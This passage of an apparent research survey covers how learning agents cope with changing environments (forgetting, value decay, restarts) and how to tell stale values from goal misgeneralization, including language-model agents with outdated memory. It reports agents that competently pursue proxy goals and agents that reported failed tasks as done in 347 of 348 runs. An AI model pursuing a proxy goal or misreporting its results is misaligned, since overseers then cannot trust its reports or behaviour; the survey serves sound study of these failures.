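*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a controller that learns the properties of the system it steers. When the controller works properly, the system's output contains only random noise, so a rise above that noise level reveals a change without the need for deliberate experiments. The result covers only changes that cause such a rise.

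Forced exploration is also unnecessary if the learner's ordinary rule already tries poor options often enough, which is about $\sqrt{T\log T}$ times according to Huang and colleagues' analysis. But such a rule does worse when the environment doesn't change, so the learner still loses reward by checking poor options. For general changes, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) still treats forced exploration as essential for reliable detection.

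Forced exploration looks less important in simulations. Huang and colleagues ran their best method for ten million rounds with about 126 changes, 20 times with forced exploration and 20 times without. Average regret was 20,729 with it and 22,260 without it. They take this as confirmation that forced exploration helps over long horizons, but the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1,660. Regret varied nearly twice as much between runs without forced exploration, as one would expect if it mainly prevents rare missed changes that add a lot of regret.

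The experiment is also a weak test of the worst case, in which an option the learner ignores becomes the best. The average detection delay was 35 rounds with or without forced exploration. At the exploration rate used, each option got a forced try only about once every 3,500 rounds, even after a hundred alarms. Nearly all the detected changes must therefore have shown up in options the learner was already playing, so a simulation of this kind can't show how much a learner loses in the worst case.

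## Forgetting and restarts in agents that act over many steps

In a bandit problem, trying a neglected option once gives the agent a fresh payoff, which affects only that option's cached value. In an environment with many steps, a changed payoff alters the value of every action that leads to it, and the agent may have to take many steps before it sees the new payoff.

Random exploration seldom produces such trips. Suppose a state lies ten moves off the agent's usual route, and each move goes against the agent's current preference. If the agent picks at random between two actions on one move in ten, it makes each necessary move with probability 0.05, and all ten in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. The agent needs a reason to make the whole journey, such as high cached values along the way.

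A learned model can also omit a route that exists. Suppose a room has two doors, exactly one of which is locked at any time, and the lock switches between them from time to time. If the agent happens to try each door only while it is locked, its model will show the room as unreachable, although the agent could have entered at any moment through the other door. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives this danger, which earlier researchers called "the perils of drift", as one reason to prefer model-free methods in changing environments.

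They also prove how much regret is unavoidable. They measure change by a variation budget $\Delta$, which adds up the largest change in any reward and in any action's transition probabilities from one run to the next. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, runs of $H$ moves and $T$ moves in total, every algorithm has a regret of at least order

$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}$$

on some problem. Doubling the number of states raises this minimum by about 26%, and doubling the length of a run raises it by about 59%.

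### Old moves in the replay buffer

Two widely used model-free agents, DQN and SAC, store their experience and train on it repeatedly. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network, and SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a separate policy network to handle continuous actions. Both are off-policy, so they can learn from actions chosen by an earlier policy. The Q-learning update needs only the state, action, reward and next state, so it doesn't matter why the agent chose that action.

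It matters when a stored move took place. A move stored before a car's engine weakened still shows a push producing the old speed, so updating on it raises the value of a manoeuvre that no longer works.

An experiment by Störck and colleagues shows how long outdated experience can stay in a replay buffer. In their ChooseBox environment, an agent earns a reward for picking up one box and a penalty for picking up the other. The boxes swap roles after 500,000, 1,000,000 and 1,500,000 moves, and the agent's observations look the same before and after a swap. The DQN agent's buffer holds the last million moves. From the first swap until the experiment ends at 2,000,000 moves, at most half of the buffer agrees with the current roles. If a box's stored pickups are split evenly between the two roles, its average reward is about 0, whichever box is currently correct.

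PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy, so it collects a batch of moves with its current policy, trains on the batch and then discards it. When the environment or reward changes, outdated moves are gone within one batch, but the network weights still contain what PPO learned earlier.

### Fading the values of untaken actions

Replacing old data corrects a value only where new data exists. Researchers who model animal behaviour have used a rule that also changes the values of actions the animal doesn't take. After each choice, the chosen action's value moves towards the reward as usual, and every other action's value fades:

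$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(a) + \eta\,b \qquad \text{for every action } a \text{ not taken}$$

The forgetting rate $\eta$ (eta) sets how fast unused values return to the baseline $b$, which is often 0. This rule changes the value itself, whereas discounted UCB, the bandit method that gradually discounts past evidence, leaves an unused option's average alone and lowers only its weight.

Störck and colleagues trace the rule to work on rodents, including studies by Ito and Doya (2009) and by Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022). Ito and Doya's *Validation of Decision-Making Models and Analysis of Decision Variables* compared models of rats' choices. In Beron, Neufeld and colleagues' *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*, thirsty mice chose between two options whose chances of reward changed over time. *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation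 trade-off in rats* added the rule to a model of rats choosing between levers, where the correct lever changed periodically, to better match how behaviour developed between changes.

Fading towards 0 does not make an animal recheck an option it avoids. Suppose a reward counts as 1, the favourite lever has a value of 0.7, the other has 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.3. After five choices of the favourite, the other lever's value has dropped to 0.08, so the animal is less likely to try it. If the favourite then stops giving rewards and its value falls at the same rate of 0.3, both values shrink by the same factor on each trial. After five losses the gap has narrowed from about 0.62 to 0.10, and the animal chooses almost at random. It returns to the neglected lever because the favourite has become almost as unattractive.

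Forgetting the value of unchosen options produces behavior that looks much like a simple tendency to repeat choices, so some models include both. For example, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* fits mouse choices with a fading value for the unchosen option and a separate term for repetition.

People's choices in a two-step task also fit the rule. In *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, Toyama, Katahira and Ohira (2019) had 29 students choose between rockets that each led to one of two aliens, whose payoffs drifted slowly. The model predicted choices substantially better when its values for unselected options moved towards a freely fitted default. Including forgetting also strongly affected the estimated mix of model-based and model-free choices, so a study that leaves it out may misjudge how much people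 plan.

If a model with forgetting fits choices better, that does not prove that anything has faded from memory. In many two-choice tasks, one option is good while the other is bad, so a loss on the left is also evidence about the right. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* compared Q-learning models with models that infer which of two hidden situations is in effect. The inference models described the mice's choices better across all sessions and reproduced their pattern of switching, which the Q-learning models did not.

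### Fading values at random places

The rodent rule fades only the other actions in the state the animal is in. An agent with many states has to reach values elsewhere, and Störck and colleagues' Space-sampled Value Decay (SsVD) does this by picking a state $s'$ at random from the whole state space, whether or not the agent has been there, and fading all its action values:

$$Q(s',a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s',a) + \eta\,b \qquad \text{for every action } a$$

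The ordinary updates continue alongside. A state the agent still visits gets regular corrections, and a state it has left drifts to the baseline.

In the two-arm example, a baseline of 0 would lower the value of the right door while the agent goes left, so the agent would not discover an improvement on the right. For decay to prompt a check, the baseline has to exceed the value of the door the agent currently favours. Suppose the baseline $b$ is 5, $\eta$ is 0.01, and the ordinary step size is 0.1. Each walk down the left arm gives every value in that arm one ordinary update and every value in both arms one decay step. The right door's value then overtakes the left's after about 160 walks.

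Decay also distorts values that are still correct. With the same settings and a baseline of 0, the last room on the left settles at 3.63 instead of 4. Each earlier value loses another 9% because it builds on a value that is already too low, and the left door settles at about 2.47. The decay acts like extra discounting. If the agent also kept trying a payoff of 3 that was one move away, that payoff would settle at a value of 2.72, and the agent would wrongly prefer it to the payoff of 4.

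Störck and colleagues derive a limit on the error of a value that has received only decay steps for $\tau$ moves. Let $Q^*_t$ be the correct value now, $\epsilon$ the error at the last ordinary update, and $\Delta_Q$ the most that the correct value can change in one move. Then

$$|Q_t-Q_t^*| \;\le\; \big(1-(1-\eta)^\tau\big)\,|Q_t^*-b| \;+\; (1-\eta)^\tau\big(|\epsilon|+\Delta_Q\,\tau\big)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of how far off the baseline is and how far off the old estimate may be, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the smaller of the two. The best rate is therefore $\eta = 1$ (complete forgetting) if the old estimate may be further off, and $\eta = 0$ (no forgetting) if the baseline is further off.

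The result determines how long an agent should keep an old value. For example, if a value was exact when last updated, can change by at most 0.01 per move, and differs from the baseline by 2, the agent should keep it for 200 moves and then drop it. In practice the agent doesn't know the correct value, so Störck and colleagues use a forgetting rate between keeping the old value fully and dropping it completely.

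An intermediate forgetting rate can also be better than either extreme, because the result comes from minimising an upper bound on the error, not the error itself. Suppose the left door's old value is 4, its correct value is now 1 and the baseline is 0. Keeping the old value leaves an error of 3, forgetting it completely leaves an error of 1, and letting it fade to a quarter leaves no error.

### Six changing environments

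For neural networks, Störck and colleagues add a second training loss that pulls the network's output at sampled states slightly towards the baseline. They tested this in six environments. The pushing force weakens in CartPole, the engine weakens in MountainCar, and the cart gets lighter in InvertedPendulum. The target changes in ChooseBox and in the discrete-control and continuous-control versions of a lunar lander with two pads.

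Each agent had a single copy of the environment and learned throughout, except for a version that stopped learning early. The comparison included PPO, periodic network resets that kept the replay buffer, and L2ToInit, which pulls the network's weights towards their starting values. The table shows the average return over all of training, with ten runs per environment.

| Environment | DQN or SAC | With value decay | L2ToInit | Network resets | PPO | Stopped learning |
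|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 98.9 | 394.3 | 108.3 | 213.8 | **475.5** | 48.7 |
| MountainCar | −187.3 | −177.3 | −171.9 | −187.3 | **−147.8** | −200.0 |
| InvertedPendulum | 945.0 | **984.1** | 901.1 | 911.0 | 860.1 | 390.2 |
| Lander, discrete | −280.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 1.8 | **24.1** | −110.9 |
| Lander, continuous | −25.7 | −0.3 | **1.5** | −4.1 | −0.2 | −37.0 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | **1.6** | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

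Value decay outperformed plain DQN or SAC in every environment. PPO came first in three environments and L2ToInit in one, although the differences between the leading methods on the continuous lander were tiny. PPO failed to learn ChooseBox, and its return on InvertedPendulum fell sharply late in training. Value decay had the best average rank, 2.0 compared with 2.3 for PPO, but the difference was not statistically significant.

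Forgetting outdated values probably explains only part of the improvement. When nothing changed, value decay still improved learning in five of the six environments and made no difference in ChooseBox. In MountainCar every move gives a reward of -1, so no correct value can be above 0, yet plain DQN's values near the goal grew to large positive numbers. These values were not stale, because they had never been correct. Switching to an activation function that limits the size of the network's internal signals also stopped this growth, without any forgetting.

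The baseline of 0 in MountainCar is optimistic for the same reason. The values of states just outside the agent's usual path rose towards 0, which made those states attractive when the old way of swinging up the hill stopped working. Störck and colleagues tested strong optimism separately in environments that never changed, including DeepSea, a grid where only one sequence of moves reaches the treasure. A random policy finds the treasure with probability $2^{-N}$ on a grid of width $N$. With an optimistic baseline, the agent reliably solved grids of width 50.

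The method needs a way to sample valid states. ChooseBox has only 2,016 possible arrangements, and the environment's software could generate them. For the other environments, Störck and colleagues sampled within the known limits of each observation. Random pixels almost never form a possible camera image, so an agent that sees images would need a generator of realistic states.

### Starting again from optimistic values

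A restart discards all cached values at once. Mao and colleagues' RestartQ-UCB divides training into periods of equal length. At the start of each period, it clears its counts and averages and sets every value to the highest return still possible, which is 10 if ten moves remain and each can give a reward of at most 1. Within a period, values can only fall as evidence arrives, and a bonus for uncertainty slows the fall.

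This gives the agent a reason to travel far. The early moves on a neglected route keep high values for as long as the later states do, much as the bonuses in Dyna-Q+ add up along a route. If the right end has improved since the last restart, the agent will find out.

The number of periods is

$$D = S^{-1/3}A^{-1/3}\Delta^{2/3}H^{-2/3}T^{1/3}$$

With five states, five actions, runs of five moves, 50,000 moves in total and a variation budget of 10, the formula gives 20 periods of 500 runs each. The regret exceeds the unavoidable minimum by only a factor of $H^{1/3}$ and logarithmic factors. Choosing $D$ requires knowing the variation budget, but Mao and colleagues also give a version that learns the budget and has a somewhat weaker guarantee.

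A full restart discards every cached value, even if only one payoff has changed. In the two-arm example, it discards the five correct values on the right along with the five stale ones on the left. Because it runs on a schedule, it also happens when nothing has changed.

### Smaller and better-timed restarts

Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems. Their partial restart keeps each learned value and raises it only by the most that the correct value could have changed:

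$$\Delta_r + \tfrac12\,\Delta_p\,Q_{\max}$$

Here $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_p$ are the budgets for changes in rewards and in transition probabilities, and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest correct value at any later step. The factor of one half appears because $\Delta_p$ counts probability that moves from one state to another twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

Suppose the agent has learned values of 4 for the left door and 2 for the right, no reward can exceed 10, and rewards have changed by at most 1. A full restart sets both values to 10, so the agent has to explore both arms again. A partial restart sets them to 5 and 3. As long as the reward at the left end is more than 3, the agent never has to check the right arm, because the reward there can't exceed 3.

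This saving depends on knowing the budgets, which Nonaka and colleagues call a strong assumption. An agent that has to overestimate them ends up doing something close to a full restart. The budget is a single number for the whole environment, so a drop of 3 at the left end also raises every value on the right by 3.

Their adaptive restart decides when to start again by comparing rewards. The agent records how much it earned in its first learning period ($r_L$), in its best period of the same length ($r_B$) and in the latest one ($r_C$). With $n$ such periods left, it restarts if

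$$r_C\,n \;<\; r_L + r_B\,(n-1)$$

If $r_L$ is 20, $r_B$ is 50 and $r_C$ is 45, restarting loses 30 points to learning and gains 5 points per period, so it is worthwhile only when more than six periods remain. The rule assumes that relearning will restore the best reward so far, which may be impossible if an engine has weakened permanently. Nonaka and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule misses any change that does not affect the agent's reward, including every improvement in an option the agent avoids.

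Selective restarts change only some values. When an action's estimate differs from its estimate at the previous visit, the agent goes back over the moves that led to that action and shifts their values in the direction of the change. This resembles prioritized sweeping, but the size of each shift is a heuristic without a proof.

Nonaka and colleagues tested the methods in a small random environment and in a combination lock, whose sparse rewards are hard to find. Adaptive and partial restarts together reduced regret by 74% in the random environment and by 45% in a lock that changed abruptly every 1,001 runs. Selective restarts reduced regret by 91% in that lock, though they began to accumulate regret after thousands of runs.

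These figures come from five trials per setting, and the partial restarts had the correct budgets. The 91% also combines the effects of selective restarts and a faster learning algorithm, RandomizedQ, because the comparison did not include RandomizedQ without restarts. RestartQ-UCB did badly mainly because it restarted so often while its old policy was still earning the maximum, which is more direct evidence for better timing.

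### Looking for a change before relearning

An agent that restarts only after an alarm may wait a long time, because a good policy can keep it from seeing evidence of a change. In Chen and colleagues' simulated warehouse, the best policy when demand is low is to keep little stock. If demand then rises, the shelves soon empty and the agent sees few of the extra customers. When average daily demand rose from 2 items to 4, the alarm took 175 days on average under the learned policy and 19 days when the warehouse was always full. Keeping the warehouse full also revealed a fall in demand sooner, but the benefit was smaller.

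Because keeping the warehouse full is expensive, Chen and colleagues use two thresholds. When the running total of unusual rewards passes the lower threshold, the agent fills the warehouse and stops updating its cached values. If the total falls back, the agent returns to its learned policy. If the total passes the upper threshold, the agent resets its values and relearns. In 10,000 simulated runs, this method earned more after the change than an alarm with one threshold. It works because the designers knew which policy reveals demand and because each simulation contained only one change.

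A false alarm in this design erases a table of correct values, and Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so that false alarms occurred in about 1% of runs. They also found that resetting to values that favour larger orders when stock is low sped up relearning when demand was high, while resetting to random values earned more when demand was low.

An agent can also limit the loss by storing what it has learned and switching back to it later. RL-CD, which da Silva and colleagues introduced in 2006, keeps several models of the environment, uses whichever currently predicts best, and builds a new one when none predicts well. If the left end alternates between a reward of 4 and a reward of 1, the agent can learn each situation once and then switch between them. This helps only if old conditions return, as is also true of keeping old samples in a replay buffer.

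## Telling an outdated value from a misgeneralized goal

An agent that keeps heading for a place that no longer gives reward may have the right goal and outdated information, or it may have learned a wrong goal that did no harm until conditions changed. Its behavior can look the same in either case. Fresh data and extra planning help correct stale values, but they may have no effect on a wrong goal or may make it more harmful.

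### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it in deep learning agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They distinguish it from capability failure, in which an agent gets stuck or acts at random when conditions change.

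In one experiment, agents learned to play arcade-style games using PPO. A program generated varied levels, so the agents had to learn general skills instead of memorising moves. The test levels then broke a link that had always held in training.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
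| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second version | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with two chests per key | Two keys per chest | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

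In CoinRun, the only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. The agents ran past it while still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They picked it up more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, so they hadn't ignored it completely. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often.

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal during training but diverges from it later. They expect an agent to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or yields reward more often. Collecting keys is a likely example, because the agent needs a key for every chest and so makes progress towards the proxy sooner.

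*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. The paper calls a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy can do badly on it. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues only the proxy then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of that average may therefore produce this agent, which will do badly once most levels are distinguishing.

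In experiments on three simulated maze tasks, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced misgeneralizing agents in two of the tasks until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third task, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

### Right once, or never right

In the two-arm example, the left door's cached value of 4 was correct until the payoff dropped. A misgeneralized goal has no earlier period when it was correct. The CoinRun agents learned to favour the end of the level, where the coin always was in training. Training contained no level whose end lacked a coin, so their preference for such an end never matched any reward. It is the same kind of value as the arbitrary ones a network gives to states it has never seen.

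The two failures also follow different kinds of change. A value becomes stale when the rules change, and the agent may see no sign of the change. In CoinRun, the rule stayed the same and the coin was visible on the screen, so the agent had all the information it needed but relied on the wrong part of it.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't distinguish it from an outdated value. The definition requires low reward and behaviour that looks goal-directed, which they judge by whether pursuit of some goal explains the agent's path better than an unoptimized rule does. In a test on a small grid, one agent walked to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved, and the method gave a probability above 0.999 that it was goal-directed. The probability was only 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. But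 an agent that had correctly learned the goal's position, and hadn't noticed that the goal had moved, would take the same path as the first agent and get the same score.

The method therefore separates competent agents from incompetent ones. An experimenter has to change something else and see how a competent agent responds to find out whether it has an outdated value or a wrong goal.

### What each failure predicts

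In the devaluation experiment, if the agent goes right after experiencing the lower reward at the left end, the old reward no longer controls its choice. If it goes left, the cause is harder to identify, because it could have stale cached values or a goal of reaching the left end regardless of the reward there.

Devaluing the suspected proxy, as well as the intended goal, can help tell an outdated value from a misgeneralized goal. Suppose an agent in the game with keys and chests seems to want keys. The experimenter makes chests worthless for one copy of the agent and keys unpleasant for another. An agent that plans how to get keys will ignore the first change and respond to the second, while an agent that runs on cached values will at first respond to neither.

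*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to devalue an outcome for an agent built on a language model. The experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or can tell it that the outcome is now worthless, which isn't possible with a rat. The paper also notes that an agent can solve these simple tasks in many ways, so one good result is weak evidence about how it chooses.

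If the agent can learn in the new conditions, the speed of its recovery is further evidence. In the two-arm example, an agent that uses one-step TD with a step size of 0.1 should first go right on the 57th run. An agent that goes right after a single visit must have a model or some other way to combine facts. A stale value doesn't explain an agent that still goes left after several hundred runs, unless its step size shrinks with experience. Neural networks have no exact schedule, so the best comparison is a second agent of the same design that learns the new conditions from scratch.

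Whether an agent recovers from a misgeneralized goal depends mainly on how often it encounters cases where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior. In one task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for much longer without adding such cases, and the agents became only slightly more robust.

Moving the payoff a second time is also useful, because an agent that has only corrected the value of a place has to relearn after each move, while one that has learned to go for the coin walks straight to its new position. The second move can also show that retraining hasn't fixed the problem, since an agent retrained with the coin always at the left-hand end may just have learned to go left.

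The experimenter can also block the usual route. An agent with cached values then tries the route with the next-highest value, even if it leads to the same barrier, as the middle path did in Tolman and Honzik's maze. If the agent finds another way to its old destination, it is doing more than repeating stored actions, though policy networks trained on many varied levels may get around an unfamiliar obstacle without planning. The detour doesn't show whether the destination was ever right.

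If the agent fails to find another way, the experimenter should first check that it can complete an equally hard route elsewhere. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal, so it tests agents on changed grids as difficult as the originals.

Removing an obstacle can show which proxy an agent has learned. The coin in CoinRun always lay beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to reach the wall or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through every one of the 114 times it got there.

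The last test compares the agent's predictions with the rewards it received before the change. A stale value matches the old payoff, and past records show that it was accurate then. For example, a large replay buffer pulled DreamerV2's estimate of a changed reward towards the old payoff. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined PPO's critic, the network that estimates values, on 950 images. It gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. That estimate had never been correct for levels with the coin elsewhere.

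An agent's values don't always explain its actions. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the policy continued through it. The two networks had learned different proxies from the same rewards, so an experimenter who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

| Test | Stale cached value | Planner with an outdated reward model | Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|---|---|
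| Lower the payoff separately, then test without feedback | Still goes to the old end | Switches if the new payoff has replaced the old one in its model | Still goes, unless the payoff is part of what it pursues |
| Let it learn in the new conditions | Recovers at the rate its update rule implies | Recovers when its reward model does | Recovers only with enough cases that separate proxy and goal |
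| Block the usual route | Tries the next-best stored route | Finds another way to the old end | Finds another way to its own goal, if it has the skill |
| Compare its predictions with past rewards | Accurate before the change | Accurate before the change | Accurate only where proxy and goal coincided |

### Agents that have stopped learning

Designers often fix an agent's weights when training ends, as Langosco and colleagues did, so their agents learned nothing from the test levels. This makes the first two tests much less informative. A separate phase with a lower payoff doesn't change a frozen policy that has no memory, so the agent will go left whether its goal is right or wrong. It also can't recover, however long it stays in the new conditions.

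The other two tests still work, but a policy network without a critic or a model may make no predictions to inspect, so the training record becomes more important. If the agent handled levels with the coin in many places before the change and fails now, the change is probably the cause. If the coin never moved in training, the agent's past success doesn't show which goal it learned.

An experimenter with access to the weights can also resume training a copy of the agent in the new conditions and leave the original unchanged. The copy's recovery is informative only if the experimenter controls the mix of cases. If the copy trains with the coin in many places, it may lose a misgeneralized goal during the test, which looks like the correction of an outdated value.

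### Planning well with an old reward

A planner with an outdated reward model is the hardest agent to classify from its behaviour, because it still has an accurate model of the environment. It gets around obstacles and pursues the old reward as competently as a misgeneralizing agent pursues its proxy.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why the difference between knowledge and goals matters for an agent with a transition model, which predicts the next state, and a reward model, which predicts that state's reward. A better transition model would usually make the agent more capable in new conditions. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, a better transition model makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

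Suppose the left end used to pay 4 and now costs the agent 5, but the agent's reward model still contains the 4. If a poor transition model makes the agent lose its way and collect nothing in 40% of runs, its average reward is −3. With a better transition model, it loses its way in only 5% of runs, and the average falls to −4.75. The improvement lowers the average because the left end's reward is now negative. If the left end still paid 1, the same improvement would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.95, though the agent would never collect the 2 at the right end.

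Ngo and colleagues make this argument about misgeneralized goals, but it applies to any wrong reward model, including an outdated one. A few current payoffs from the left end are enough to correct an outdated reward model, provided they replace the old ones, but correcting one that learned a proxy takes examples in which the proxy is present and the reward is not.

### Outdated memory in language-model agents

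A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but its context changes. Earlier messages, saved notes and retrieved records all affect what it does next. Experimenters can therefore compare the same model on the same task with and without that material.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, made this comparison with six models and three small services (a calendar, a task list and a mail client). An agent completed one task and then a similar one. Between the two, the service could change a detail without notice, such as renaming the field "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted calls in the old form but ignored the unrecognized field, so it stored a meeting without participants.

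In one set of tests, the meaning of a number changed, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, and the documentation gave only the allowed range. Agents with valid experience always succeeded, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, and agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. When the documentation was complete, agents with no experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, and agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%.

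These results suggest that the agents had outdated information, not a wrong goal. The same models did what the user wanted when they had no history to rely on. In 97 runs, an agent made a call in the old form and then read back what the service had stored. It noticed and corrected the error in 94 of them. An agent with a different goal would have had no reason to correct it.

The agents stored a call that had worked, which resembles a learned policy more than an estimate of reward. Success with outdated experience fell with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Overtrained rats also became less sensitive to a change, but the similarity is only in behaviour, and Xu and colleagues haven't established why the agents stop checking. They also used small artificial services and a single simple agent design, so the exact rates may not carry over to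 other systems.

Other studies found agents that hold the correct information but don't use it. In *STALE*, a test of language models by Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), a user might say that they cycle to work and much later mention a broken leg. A model that still assumes the user cycles has observed the change but not propagated it. When the new fact concerned the same thing as the old one, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised that the memory was out of date in 92% of cases if asked directly, but rejected a question that assumed the old fact in only 30%. When the new fact affected the old one indirectly, as the broken leg affects cycling, the figures fell to 69% and 14%.

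In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system supplied the correct, latest value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *When Memory Lies* (2026) sets up a cleaner case, in which agents navigating a grid can see every square but also receive notes from before a change, about 9% to 14% of which are out of date. An agent that follows an outdated note has trusted its memory over what it can see.

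Instructions can go out of date too. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to make them minimise emissions for the next ten. The agents could still see the record of the first phase. They nearly always followed one goal completely, and how often they stuck with the old one varied greatly between model families. The old goal was correct until the instructions changed, so sticking with it is closer to a stale value than to goal misgeneralization.

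Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, found a similar-looking failure with a different source. They took states from recorded runs and swapped in a new task that made the recorded next action wrong. As they fine-tuned models on example runs, the models became more likely in most settings to take the recorded action anyway. One model restated its new task, to put two phones in the safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. In the example runs, a model could usually predict the next action from its surroundings without using the task, so it could fit the runs by following those cues. This is close to goal misgeneralization. Clearing the history would remove some of the cues but not the tendency in the weights to follow them.

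Large models also show part of this tendency. When Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed the models to ask for clarification, GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81% of responses in a household simulation and 95% in a shopping simulation. In a science simulation, it acted in only 37% of responses and usually asked what the task was.

Asking the agent about its goal gives a partial answer. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that the goals agents stated at the end of a simulation mostly matched their behaviour, including when the agents had drifted from their instructions. But agents' claims about results can be badly wrong. In Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs. An agent with outdated information can describe its goal correctly and still be wrong about whether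 it achieved that goal.

### Which remedy fits which diagnosis

An agent that hasn't observed the change has to check for it. Xu and colleagues told agents to read back the stored result before reporting success, which raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. This check took more than twice as many model calls as valid experience did. Telling agents to read the documentation, in an instruction placed next to the request, raised success to 99% when the documentation contained the answer, but only to 25% when it didn't. Putting the same instruction in the general system prompt lowered success to 29%. Merely announcing an update raised success to 50%.

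If the agent has observed the change but still acts on old conclusions, those conclusions need to be updated too. *PACMI* (2026) records which memories depend on which others. When new evidence replaces one memory, the system marks those that depend on it and keeps the old versions as history. This resembles prioritized sweeping. Chao and colleagues' system, CUPMEM, decides whether related memories still hold when new evidence arrives. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score on their test from 8.7% to 68.0%. On ordinary requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, it scored only 32% and 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro without such a system scored 71% and 55%. Marking a memory as outdated evidently doesn't ensure that the agent plans with the new one.

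A plan can also still reflect an old instruction after the user has corrected it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the choice of files and the half-finished code still follow the first interpretation, so later repairs keep reproducing the mistake. It recommends restarting from the current specification, with the authoritative sources and the next action stated at the beginning.

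Updating stale values does not repair a misgeneralized goal, because the agent's information may already be current. The repair requires training cases that separate the proxy from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods in which a second program, the adversary, selects training levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible, a shortfall called regret. If the agent should reach the cheese but goes to the corner instead, the adversary selects levels with the cheese elsewhere. They proved that an agent trained to within a small margin of the best worst-case regret is within the same margin of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

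Real adversaries were less reliable than the theorem's ideal one. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, they prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest adversary, which knew the best possible return for each level, succeeded at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate that return in the task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. The method also depends on a reliable reward in the rare levels, and it offers no protection if the reward changes after training.

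Designers can't always alter the training levels. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, changed the reward instead. They paused an agent two thirds of the way through its training in the cheese maze and had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of its runs in mazes with the cheese in other places. They trained a reward model on those preferences and used it for the remaining training in the original mazes. They tested ten sizes of the corner region where the cheese could appear during training, and the agent did better in new mazes for seven of them. It did no better when the cheese was always in the same spot, because reaching the cheese then always meant reaching the corner. The study seems to have trained one pair of agents per size, so some of the differences may be chance.

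Liu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with a penalty that applies when the recorded response becomes too easy to predict under a different task. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate in unfamiliar settings from 42.5% to 47.6%. The improvement is modest, but the penalty changes the weights, which is where this failure lies.

### Where the distinction blurs

In the first maze experiment, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, so "the cheese is in the upper right corner" was as true then as "the left end gives a reward of 4". If the designers wanted an agent for that particular arrangement, moving the cheese makes the agent's values stale. If they wanted an agent that finds cheese, the agent misgeneralized. The training is identical in both cases, so the diagnosis depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues accept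 this for the second maze, where choosing the yellow gem is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

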